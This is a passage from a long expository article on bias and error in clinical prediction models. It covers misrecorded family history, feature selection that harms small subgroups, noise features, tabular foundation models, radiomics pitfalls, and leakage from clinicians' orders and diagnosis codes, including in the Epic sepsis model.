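Missing data bias the estimated risk ratio more when the feature is common. *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases* gives an example in which half of the patients took a drug and the true risk ratio was 2. If the database misses 20% of the users, the estimated ratio falls to 1.7. If only 8% of the patients had taken the drug, missing the same proportion of users would lower the estimate only to 1.97.

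When a family history is uncommon, false reports of it do more damage than missed ones. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* gives the general two-by-two table for both kinds of error. Suppose 6% of people have a family history and all report it, but 3% of the others report one by mistake. Almost a third of the reported histories are then false, and a true ratio of 1.74 appears as 1.50.

Some evidence suggests that people make such mistakes about bowel cancer. *Colorectal cancer ascertainment through cancer registries, hospital episode statistics, and self-reporting* found that only 69% of the British women who reported by post that they had had the disease were correct, and some had mistaken a benign polyp for cancer. In American studies, the figure was 54%. These women were describing their own health, and reports about relatives could be more or less accurate. Even if only 54% of Black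 participants' reports and all of white participants' reports were correct, the ratio would be about 1.40, still above the interval for Black participants. Some mix of recording errors and chance is plausible, especially as the true ratio in white participants could be as low as 1.25.

Zink and colleagues found that the difference persisted with other codings of family history, with other definitions of cancer, and after controlling for education, income and insurance. These checks make it less likely that the difference results from one analytic choice, but they do not show that under-recording caused it.

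Another cohort's estimates differ in the opposite direction. Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues (2017), in *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer*, followed 75,999 women in the Women's Health Initiative, a US study of postmenopausal women. Among Black women, those with a family history had 1.80 times the rate of colorectal cancer of those without one (interval 1.10 to 2.93). Among white women, the ratio was 1.31 (1.11 to 1.55). Only 98 Black women developed the disease, so the team did not test the difference between the two ratios. An interaction test on the published intervals gives a p-value of 0.23.

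Family history may have been recorded more evenly in the cohort studied by Beebe-Dimmer and colleagues, who left out women with missing family histories. Among women in that cohort who did not develop cancer, 13.9% of Black women and 15.2% of white women reported an affected relative. But the cohorts also differ in age, sex and region, and the study by Zink and colleagues included only about 90 people who both reported a family history and later developed cancer. The interaction in the Zink study is statistically significant (p = 0.010), so the difference in its cohort is better established than the cause, and neither is certain to hold in other populations. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, because better questions about relatives would help if poor records explain the difference, but not if family history really is less predictive in the population that the cohort covers.

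### How selection can drop a feature that one group needs

The colorectal model kept family history but gave it the wrong weight. Automatic selection can even remove a feature that is irrelevant in a large group but highly relevant in a small one.

Suppose a training set has 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B. In each group, the outcome and two features, x1 and x2, have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the features are uncorrelated with each other. The correlation between x1 and the outcome is 0.3 in group A and 0 in group B, while the correlation between x2 and the outcome is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The pooled correlations are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for x1 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for x2. In the pooled data, x2 looks almost useless, even though its correlation with the outcome in group B is the strongest in either group.

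With features like these, a lasso that minimises half the mean squared error plus the penalty starts from each feature's pooled correlation. It moves that correlation towards zero by the size of the penalty, stopping at zero, and uses the result as the feature's weight. A penalty of 0.1 leaves x1 with a weight of 0.17 and removes x2. The table gives the mean squared error of several models in each group, ignoring sampling error. Predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1.

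| Model | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the average | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pooled regression, both features | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.913 | 1.025 |
| Pooled lasso, penalty 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.927 | 1.029 |
| Best model for A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.910 | 1.090 |
| Best model for B | 0 | 0.50 | 1.250 | 0.750 |

The lasso's error in group B is 1 + 0.17² = 1.029, so predicting the average for everyone would be more accurate for these patients. The best model for them has an error of 0.75. In group A, the lasso's error is 0.927, close to the lowest possible error of 0.91.

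Pooling causes most of the harm to group B, since ordinary regression with both features does almost as badly there. Selection mainly prevents a later fix. A developer who kept x2 could refit the weights for group B and reduce the error to 0.75, but one who kept only x1 could not get it below 1.

Other selection methods would probably make the same mistake. A filter that drops features with a correlation below 0.1 would remove x2. Backward elimination at the usual 0.05 significance level would also remove it, because x2 has a p-value of about 0.1 among the 1,000 patients, even though its correlation within group B is more than five standard errors from zero. Tuning the penalty on held-out patients would not reliably prevent this mistake, because adding x2 to a pooled model that already has x1 lowers the overall error only from 0.927 to 0.925, and random variation between samples could easily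 hide that difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the model keeps x2 only if group B makes up more than 20% of the patients.

### Errors by sex in liver and heart disease models

Patient data rarely separate the groups so neatly, and the best-known attempt to measure the effect of feature selection on men and women has serious flaws. *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* (Straw and Wu, 2022) used a public Indian dataset of 583 patients, of whom 416 had liver disease and only 142 were women. The inputs were sex and blood tests such as liver enzymes, albumin and bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver works poorly.

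On average, the blood tests varied less in women than in men, with an interquartile range of 0.145 against 0.175 after rescaling. If variance grows with the square of that range, women would have about 18% of the weight in a typical pooled slope, although they made up 24% of the patients.

Straw and Wu trained four kinds of classifier, each on a random 70% of the records, and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this 100 times. They ran every classifier on the data with the original imbalance between the sexes and on a version with equal numbers of men and women. They also ran each with all the features and with only the five kept by recursive feature elimination, a form of backward elimination. The table shows how many percentage points higher the false negative rate was in women than in men. A negative figure means it was higher in men.

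| Classifier | Unbalanced, all features | Unbalanced, five features | Balanced, all features | Balanced, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 | 18.2 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 21.2 | 29.2 | 15.5 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | 20.3 | −4.6 | 15.4 |
| Naïve Bayes | 19.3 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 22.8 |

Selection alone did not eliminate the disparity. On the unbalanced data, it narrowed the gap by about 3 points for the random forest and logistic regression, barely changed it for naïve Bayes, and widened it from 2.6 to 20.3 points for the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two classes.

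The selected features also changed after balancing. For the random forest, alkaline phosphatase (a liver enzyme) and sex became the top two, while total bilirubin and the albumin-to-globulin ratio dropped out. Straw and Wu suggest this may reflect sex differences in the biology of liver disease.

Their balancing method is a more likely cause. They used SMOTE, which creates synthetic patients by taking points between similar real ones. They added healthy patients until there were as many as sick ones, raising the total from 583 to 832, then added women until there were as many as men, raising it to 1,190. These totals mean that they oversampled the whole dataset, and they don't describe setting real patients aside for testing beforehand. A synthetic patient in the test set could therefore lie between two training patients, which would make the test too easy.

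*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) reproduced eleven published studies to measure the effect of oversampling before splitting the data. Oversampling first could produce an AUC of 0.95 on supposedly held-out data, and the reproductions came close to the published results only when they used this order. The accuracy gains that Straw and Wu report after balancing, such as a rise from 78.2% to 81.7% for the random forest, are therefore not evidence that balancing would help real women.

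Oversampling also changed how common liver disease was in each sex. In the original data, 65% of women and 73% of men had it, compared with 39% and 54% in the 832 records and 31% and 54% in the fully balanced set. A classifier that receives sex as an input can learn from such data to lower its risk estimate for every woman. This would raise the false negative rate in women, lower their false positive rate, and make sex look like a more important feature.

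The results fit this explanation. With logistic regression on the unbalanced data, the false negative rate was 24.1 points higher for women than for men and the false positive rate was 18.2 points lower, but the AUC differed by only 2.9 points. The model ranked women nearly as well as men but gave them lower scores relative to the threshold.

Even the "unbalanced" results appear to come from the 832 records. Logistic regression classified 73.3% of women and 70.5% of men correctly. These accuracies and the published error gaps cannot all be right at the original disease rates, because the model would have had to classify more than 100% of healthy women correctly. At the disease rates of the 832 records, the figures are consistent and imply that the model missed roughly 57% of women with liver disease and 33% of men with it. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence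 that the model gave the blood tests the wrong weights in women.

In a later study, *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) rebuilt random forests that predict death in 299 patients with heart failure. Base rates did not differ by sex, as 32% of both the women and the men died. The researchers combined four training sets (the original, a sex-balanced one, women only and men only) with four sets of features. The false negative rate was significantly higher in women in 13 of the 16 combinations, by 3.4 to 17.8 percentage points. Changing the features or the training data did not remove the disparity.

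One of the features was ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. It averaged 31.2% in men who died and 39.4% in men who survived, a difference of 8.2 points. Among women, the averages were 37.5% and 41.9%, a difference of 4.4 points. A pooled model trained mostly on data from the 194 men could rely too much on ejection fraction in women, and Straw and colleagues warn that using this feature alone may disadvantage them. But only 34 women died, and the gap between the 8.2-point and 4.4-point differences could be due to chance (interaction test, p = 0.25).

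Pooling can also be better than separate training. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* trained neural networks on health records to predict liver cancer in patients with fatty liver disease. A network trained on men had an AUC of 0.927, which fell to 0.834 on women, suggesting that the useful features or their weights differ by sex. The network trained on both sexes still did better than either single-sex network. It had more patients to learn from, and it could give a feature different effects in different patients, so the pooled-slope formula does not limit it as it does a regression without interactions.

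## Why irrelevant features can worsen predictions

Nakayama and colleagues warn about irrelevant features, while Churpek and colleagues kept every feature in eCARTv5, and both can be right. An irrelevant feature carries no information about the outcome once the other features are known, so its correct weight is zero. But the model estimates that weight from a limited number of patients, and the estimate will almost never be exactly zero. How much this matters depends on the number of features per patient and on whether the learning method can drop a feature. A feature list that is harmless in a large hospital network can therefore worsen predictions in a small subgroup.

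### The cost of estimating a useless weight

Suppose a regression includes an irrelevant feature, rescaled to a variance of 1. In a sample of n patients, the feature's estimated weight differs from zero by a random amount with a variance of about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance in the outcome that even the best model cannot predict. For a new patient, the model multiplies this weight by the patient's value for the feature and adds the result, which is pure error, to its prediction. Each irrelevant feature adds about σ²/n to the average squared error.

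The cost per feature rises as the number of features approaches the number of patients, because the data then contain less information to tell the weights apart. For ordinary regression on p normally distributed features, leaving out the intercept,

expected squared error on new patients = σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1)).

The table gives this error as a multiple of σ² for a model with five useful features.

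| Irrelevant features added | Error with 100 patients | Error with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 1.03 |
| 45 | 2.02 | 1.05 |
| 85 | 11.00 | 1.10 |

If the five useful features explain half of the variation in the outcome, predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 2. With 100 patients, adding 45 irrelevant features therefore makes the model no better than predicting the average. With 1,000 patients, adding the same 45 features raises the error by about 5%.

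Irrelevant features can change whether a pooled model or a separate one predicts better. In the earlier example with 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, the pooled regression had an error of about 1.03 in group B. A regression fitted to group B alone, with only x1 and x2, would have an expected error of about 0.77. Adding 48 irrelevant features would raise the separate model's error to about 1.52, which is worse than predicting the average, but would raise the pooled model's error in group B only to about 1.07.

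### Noise features that match the outcome by chance

Selecting features first may not solve this problem, because selection uses the same limited data. In a sample of n patients, the correlation between a pure-noise feature and the outcome varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The correlation for a single noise feature is rarely far from zero, but the strongest correlation among many usually is. Among 1,000 noise features, the strongest chance correlation is typically about 0.34 with 100 patients and about 0.11 with 1,000 patients.

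When there are few patients, irrelevant features can easily outrank a useful one. Suppose one feature has a true correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the other 1,000 candidates are noise, and features are ranked by their correlation in the sample. With 1,000 patients, the useful feature will almost certainly rank first. With 100 patients, at least one noise feature will rank above it about two-thirds of the time.

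A lasso has the same problem. The penalty of 0.1 in the earlier example removes features with a correlation below 0.1. In a sample of 1,000 patients, only one or two of 1,000 noise features would exceed 0.1 by chance, but in a subgroup of 100 patients, about 320 would. A stronger penalty would remove more noise features, but it would also shrink the weights of the useful features and remove the weaker ones.

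Each split in a decision tree divides the patients further, so the lower branches contain small samples. At a branch with 20 patients, the strongest of 1,000 noise features would typically have a correlation of about 0.7 with the outcome. This is one reason developers limit the depth of trees or set a minimum number of patients per branch.

### How many more patients irrelevant features require

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that the number of patients needed to learn well grows with the number of features at very different rates for different methods. For logistic regression with the lasso penalty, it grows only logarithmically if a small set of features is enough to predict well.

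Chance correlations between noise features and the outcome help explain the logarithm. The strongest one shrinks with the square root of the number of patients but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of noise features. Keeping it at 0.11 takes about 1,000 patients for 1,000 noise features, about 1,400 for 10,000, and about 2,100 for a million. A lasso with a penalty just above that level can then discard the noise features and keep the stronger real ones.

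Ng also proved a much less favourable result for rotation-invariant methods, whose predictions stay the same when the training patients and the new ones are rotated in the same way. Rotating a dataset replaces its columns with mixtures of them. With two features, age and a noise measurement, a 45-degree rotation gives one column proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. Ng showed that for any rotation-invariant method, there is a problem where a single cut-off on one feature determines the outcome, but the method needs a sample that grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

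Irrelevant features can worsen the predictions of a rotation-invariant method because it cannot use the fact that each column is a separate measurement. For such a method, a rule that depends on age alone is no simpler than one that depends on a mixture of all 1,000 columns, so it has to find the right mixture among all possible ones. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, is an example. Its weights are always a combination of the training patients' rows. With 100 patients and 1,000 independent noise-like columns, those rows span only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, and on average they capture a tenth of the squared length of the correct weight vector.

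Other rotation-invariant methods include unpenalised logistic regression, support vector machines with the usual settings, and standard neural networks with the usual random starting weights. The lasso and ordinary decision trees are not, because they deal with one column at a time.

Ng tested the difference on simulated data with 100 training examples, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. The lasso's error stayed low throughout, while the squared penalty's error quickly approached 50%, the same error rate as guessing. The lasso also did better when there were three relevant features, and when every feature carried some information but the amount fell exponentially across features.

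The linear growth is a worst case, and support vector machines can work well with very many features if the gap between the two classes is wide relative to the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant features increase the spread without widening the gap. The lasso's guarantee assumes that a few features are enough, which may not hold for a disease with hundreds of weak risk factors.

### Experiments that add or remove noise

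Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared methods on 45 datasets from varied fields, with training sets of up to 10,000 rows. They ranked each dataset's features by importance in a random forest and removed the least important first. Removing up to half of the features barely changed the accuracy of boosted trees. Boosted trees trained only on the removed features did poorly, so most of those features held little information rather than duplicating the ones that remained.

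They then compared trees with a standard rotation-invariant neural network. Removing uninformative features narrowed the trees' lead, and adding random ones widened it. To check Ng's explanation, they randomly rotated the datasets. The network's accuracy did not change, but the trees became less accurate than the network. This is good evidence that the trees' advantage comes partly from handling each feature separately. But these datasets had at least ten rows per feature, so they don't cover the datasets with few patients and many features that are common in radiomics and genetics.

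In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) added random features to 12 datasets until noise made up half or three quarters of all features. On a dataset of eye movements, a plain neural network classified 50.2% of cases correctly when three quarters of the features were noise. When a random forest selected the features first, the same kind of network reached 58.4%. On a dataset of forest types, selection raised accuracy only from 95.5% to 96.8%. In every case the selection method kept as many features as the dataset originally had, but a hospital would not know that number in advance.

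Extra features can also be useful. When Cherepanova and colleagues added products of pairs of original features instead of random numbers, the network reached 63.0% on the eye-movement data without any selection. This was higher than its score after selection from the noisy data, so the products made a useful pattern easier to learn. The researchers also found that a transformer, a network that computes how much weight to give each feature, was about as robust to noise as boosted trees.

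### Current models for tables

Since 2022, researchers have also built foundation models for tables, which they train once on a huge collection of tables. A hospital can then give the model records of its own labelled patients and of new patients, and get predictions without further training. The best-known is TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables. The first version, from 2022, lost accuracy as its developers added uninformative features, while the accuracy of boosted trees stayed fairly constant. The developers attributed this to the synthetic training tables, which contained few such features.

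Version 2 handles irrelevant features better, at least on an easy problem. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave it 1,500 training rows with two informative features and increased the total number of features from 4 to 512. The AUC stayed high and stable, and the two informative features kept receiving the most attention. However, those two features were strong enough to give an AUC of 0.974 when the table had eight columns. With 1,500 rows, the strongest chance correlation between any of 510 noise features and the outcome is only about 0.08, so most methods would be able to identify the informative features. Hu and Ghelichi used only synthetic data.

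They also added up to 128 features derived from the two informative ones. The AUC again stayed stable, but the model spread its attention over the derived features, and some of them outranked an original feature. The list of a model's most important features can therefore change even when its AUC does not.

Gene data are a harder test. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) used models to classify cancers into subtypes from thousands of molecular measurements on a few hundred patients. For breast cancer, with 18,206 features, version 2 of TabPFN had an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.967 for a random forest. Further training on synthetic tables with up to 5,000 columns, many of them noisy mixtures of other columns, raised TabPFN's AUC to 0.971. This training did not change the model's design, so version 2's weakness came largely from the tables it had trained on.

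They also simulated genetic data in which 1% of the variants affected the disease, and added more and more variants with no effect. The AUC of TabICL, another foundation model, fell towards 0.5. AUC fell least for boosted trees and the retrained TabPFN.

Newer versions have since appeared, including TabPFN-3, which Macinchem's *tabpfn 3 technical report* (2026) announced in May. The broadest recent comparison, *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026), was designed before TabPFN-3 appeared. It tested 23 models, including TabPFN 2.5 and TabICL version 2, on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models performed best as a family, even on small datasets with many features. But their lead over simple methods such as the lasso and ridge regression shrank as the number of features per patient rose (rank correlation −0.40, p = 0.009).

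This trend comes from comparing different datasets, so another difference, such as simpler patterns in the wide ones, could explain it. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues ran a more direct test on the 36 datasets with more than 2,000 features. They first compressed the features with principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with a smaller number of combinations that retain most of the variation. Compression improved TabICL on 26 datasets but TabPFN 2.5 on only 8 of 30. The researchers suggest that TabPFN gains less because it already includes similar steps.

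### Random features in radiomics

Radiomics combines both problems, with hundreds or thousands of features and often few patients. Gidwani, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistent Partitioning and Unproductive Feature Associations Yield Idealized Radiomic Models*, reviewed published radiomic models for mistakes that inflate their results and reproduced common ones with randomly generated features. Inconsistent partitioning, an error in how a study divides its data, made accuracy 1.4 times as high as it should have been. After correction, the AUC approached 0.5, the value expected for random features.

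Selecting features before setting test patients aside is a well-known error of this type, and it can greatly inflate measured performance. Suppose a study has 100 patients, half of whom have the outcome, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. The researchers select the ten features most correlated with the outcome in all 100 patients and only then split the data. Because they used the test patients' data to choose the features, the chance correlations persist in the test set. The best single feature would have an AUC of about 0.70 in the test set, and a sum of all ten would reach about 0.9. On new patients, both would have an AUC of 0.5.

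Gidwani and colleagues also found that random features could appear to be associated with sets of genes, which could mislead researchers into proposing a biological cause. Testing many combinations easily produces such associations. Comparing 1,000 random features with 50 gene sets takes 50,000 tests, and about 2,500 of them will have a p-value below 0.05 without correction for multiple testing.

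Discarding features that change between repeat scans does not solve this problem, because a poorly reproducible feature can still be relevant, and a perfectly stable one may have nothing to do with the disease. If 75% of the variance in a feature's recorded values is real rather than measurement noise, regression dilution leaves the feature with 87% (√0.75) of its true correlation with the outcome.

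Evidence from four collections of tumour scans supports this distinction. The test used 1,015 features per image slice and treated slices 3 mm above and below the middle of each tumour as if they were repeat scans. For colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, models restricted to reproducible features did best. For desmoid tumours, which grow in connective tissue, the less reproducible features predicted better at some cut-offs. In three of the four collections, keeping only the most reproducible features was no better than keeping them all. However, neighbouring slices show different parts of a tumour, so some of the "poorly reproducible" features may reflect real variation within it. The models were also tested only on patients from the same collections they were trained on, and an unstable feature is most likely to fail on another hospital's scanner.

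### Do thousands of record features help?

Large health-record datasets have many features but also many patients. In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They used 422,622 admissions from one centre and built 23,430 features from diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests, drugs and administrative data. The best model, which used boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.741 on test patients.

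A model with only 93 of these features, which Najafi and colleagues call demographics, had an AUC of 0.699. The group includes age, race and marital status, but also admission type, length of stay, discharge destination and insurance. Adding the other 23,337 features raised the AUC by 0.043.

The table shows the AUC of each feature group alone, and how much removing that group from the full set changed the AUC. This comparison used features compressed into 256 combined columns, which lowered the full model's AUC by only 0.001.

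| Group of features | Number | AUC alone | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and administrative | 93 | 0.699 | −0.037 |
| Laboratory summaries by organ system | 24 | 0.627 | −0.002 |
| Drug ingredients | 1,324 | 0.658 | −0.004 |
| Diagnosis codes not in the disease hierarchy | 14,905 | 0.657 | −0.004 |
| Specific disease categories | 5,413 | 0.650 | −0.005 |
| Procedures | 527 | 0.613 | −0.001 |
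| Broader disease categories | 892 | 0.553 | 0.000 |
| Broadest disease categories | 252 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

Each group of clinical features has some predictive value alone, but removing any one group reduces performance by at most 0.005 because the others supply most of the same information. The broader disease categories are also predictive on their own, but they add nothing once the specific ones are in the model. They are therefore irrelevant features in this setting, though they do no measurable harm.

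One reason is that the training set had 253,254 admissions, so the strongest chance correlation among 23,430 noise features would be below 0.01. The model also had only 300 boosted trees with at most 31 leaves each, which allows no more than 9,000 splits, so at least 14,000 of the features had no influence on its predictions. Similarly, eCARTv5 had more than 9,000 training admissions per feature, so keeping all 97 features was unlikely to reduce its accuracy much. In a comparison of models that predict opioid use disorder, accuracy also rose with more features and then levelled off.

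Najafi and colleagues also tried a smaller set of 2,481 features, in which a language model had converted the names of diagnoses and procedures into columns of numbers. Which set did better depended on the method. Boosted trees did slightly better with the larger set of 23,430 features than with the smaller one (0.741 against 0.736). Logistic regression with a squared penalty did worse with the larger set (0.705 against 0.716), as did a random forest (0.697 against 0.701). The logistic regression result is what Ng's theory would suggest, but the two sets differ in content as well as size, so the number of features may not be the cause.

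Even a large dataset can have few patients in some groups. The AUC of the best model fell steadily with age, from 0.792 in patients under 40 to 0.668 in those aged 85 or over. The study does not report the AUC of the 93-feature model by age, so it is unclear whether the extra features help the oldest patients as much as the youngest. If a hospital fitted a separate model for patients over 85, it would have far fewer admissions from which to estimate the same 23,430 weights.

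Training on more patients reduces the harm from features that carry no information about the outcome. It does not help with shortcuts, such as the scanner used, because a shortcut predicts the outcome in the training data, and a larger sample from the same hospitals only makes the estimate of its weight more precise.

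## Features that record care or equipment instead of disease

An antibiotic order predicts sepsis because a doctor already suspects an infection, and a chest drain on an X-ray predicts a collapsed lung because a doctor has already treated one. Features like these record what staff did or which equipment they used. They can be among the best predictors in the training data, so filter, wrapper and lasso methods will usually keep them. But their link with the outcome depends on local practice, so it can weaken or reverse in another hospital, year or group of patients.

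### Treatment orders that reveal a diagnosis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of health-record software, released a model to predict it, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It is a penalised logistic regression whose inputs include antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Their tests differed only in which of the model's predictions they included.

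| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early therefore came from hours when a clinician was already acting.

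The AUC of 0.47 probably understates the model's performance, though. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score it reached before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those who never had one of the orders contributed scores from their whole stay. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. If a useless model gave every patient independent random scores, a patient with 5 scores would outrank one with 15 only a quarter of the time. Real scores change slowly from one hour to the next, so the effect is smaller, but it can still push an AUC below 0.5. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that an earlier cut-off also changes the mix of patients and predictions, so the fall in AUC does not measure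 how much the model depends on clinicians' judgement.

Alert times at other hospitals also suggest that the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave little warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from boosted trees that each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the new model's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, so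 a sepsis model can do well without depending on what staff have already ordered. However, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of its flags were correct. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report a less reassuring result for the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. The AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before culture or antibiotic orders, but this is a weak test, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates the start of sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic. The lactate cut-off also raised the area under the precision-recall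 curve from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure tends to rise when the outcome is more common among the patients compared, so the cut-off probably left a sicker group, in which sepsis is more common and harder to tell from other illnesses. If so, part of the fall in AUC comes from the change of patients.

The outcome label can also reflect care instead of disease. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspects is therefore labeled as not having sepsis. If staff miss infections more often in one group, a model could miss the same patients and still look accurate in that group. Removing antibiotics from the model's inputs would not reveal the problem.

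### What an order reveals without its result

Knowing which tests clinicians ordered, without the results, can predict outcomes almost as well as the full record. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained deep networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using demographics, information available at admission, and first-day charges, which list what staff did. The networks had no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, yet they predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the whole record.

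The software can see an order that staff have already placed and may properly use it, so the order is not an error in the data. Yang and colleagues distinguish such orders from data leakage, which means using information in training or testing that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. Whether the order is a good input depends on the model's purpose. A model that allocates intensive care beds can use it, because patients need the beds whether or not doctors already know who is ill. A model meant to alert doctors to patients they have overlooked cannot gain much from it, because doctors have already noticed the patients who have orders.

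Removing clinicians' orders from a model's inputs does not fully remove the influence of their suspicions. A worried nurse may measure blood pressure more often, so the number of readings and the chance of catching an abnormal one also reflect suspicion of illness.

The weight a model gives to a test order can also be wrong for a group that staff investigate less. Suppose 5% of patients deteriorate in each of two groups. In group A, staff order a lactate test for 60% of the patients who will deteriorate and 5% of the others. In group B, they order it for 30% and 5%. The risk of deterioration in group A is then about 39% for patients with an order and 2% for those without. In group B, it is 24% and about 4%.

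| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate ordered | 38.7% | 24.0% |
| Lactate not ordered | 2.2% | 3.7% |

A model trained on group A relies too much on the test order in group B. It overstates the risk of B's tested patients. It also understates the risk of the untested ones, who include 70% of the patients in B who will deteriorate, so it helps least with the patients staff have missed.

Treatment can reverse a feature's apparent effect. For example, asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients because hospitals sent those with asthma straight to intensive care.

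### Codes and measurements from after the event

Diagnosis codes cause leakage when a model uses them to predict an event during the same hospital stay, because staff add and revise codes as the stay goes on and finalise them only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict in-hospital death from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, 2.0% of which ended in death. The AUCs were 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that used far more of the same hospital's data.

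Among the strongest features in the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. A doctor who could already see these codes would not need the prediction. A less obvious predictor, superficial injury to the cornea, ranked 17th in the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians document minor problems mainly when a patient is stable.

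Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used the hospital's public databases. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission, although the databases' documentation warns against it. Keeping only the codes flagged as present on admission is not a reliable fix, because coders assign the flag after they assign the codes. They recommend using the time each entry reached the record, and confirming with clinicians and data staff what that time represents.

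Measurements that accumulate over a hospital stay leak information about the outcome in the same way. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rates 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias in their choice of predictors, mainly because they used features whose values could not be known at the time of prediction. Seven final models used the total time a patient had a catheter. In one study, infected patients had a catheter for 21 days and the others for 7. Longer use raises the risk of infection, but infection also keeps patients in hospital, which may prolong catheter use. The total is therefore partly a cause and partly a consequence of infection, and a nurse cannot know it when inserting the catheter.

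Some features define the disease. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood, so a model that uses creatinine is restating the diagnosis. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5% without such features and 98.75% to 100% with them. All four figures are multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 80 patients. If so, the gap between 97.5% and 98.75% is one patient, and the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

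### New hospitals, new software, later years

Doctors rarely observe a disease process directly. They record tests, images, drugs and notes that somebody chose to order or write. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue that these choices are a major reason why models perform worse at new sites. Hospitals differ in which tests they order and when, in their instruments and reference ranges, and in which patients they measure. A hospital can also change over time. The problem dates from the start of the field, when a diagnostic model from 1961 failed on outside data soon after its publication.

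A software change provides an unusually clean example. In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units, and each measurement got a new code. Heart rate went from item 211 to item 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the true years of 21,877 stays; the public version of the data hides these years. They trained models to predict death using data from the first 24 hours of care, then tested them on later years.

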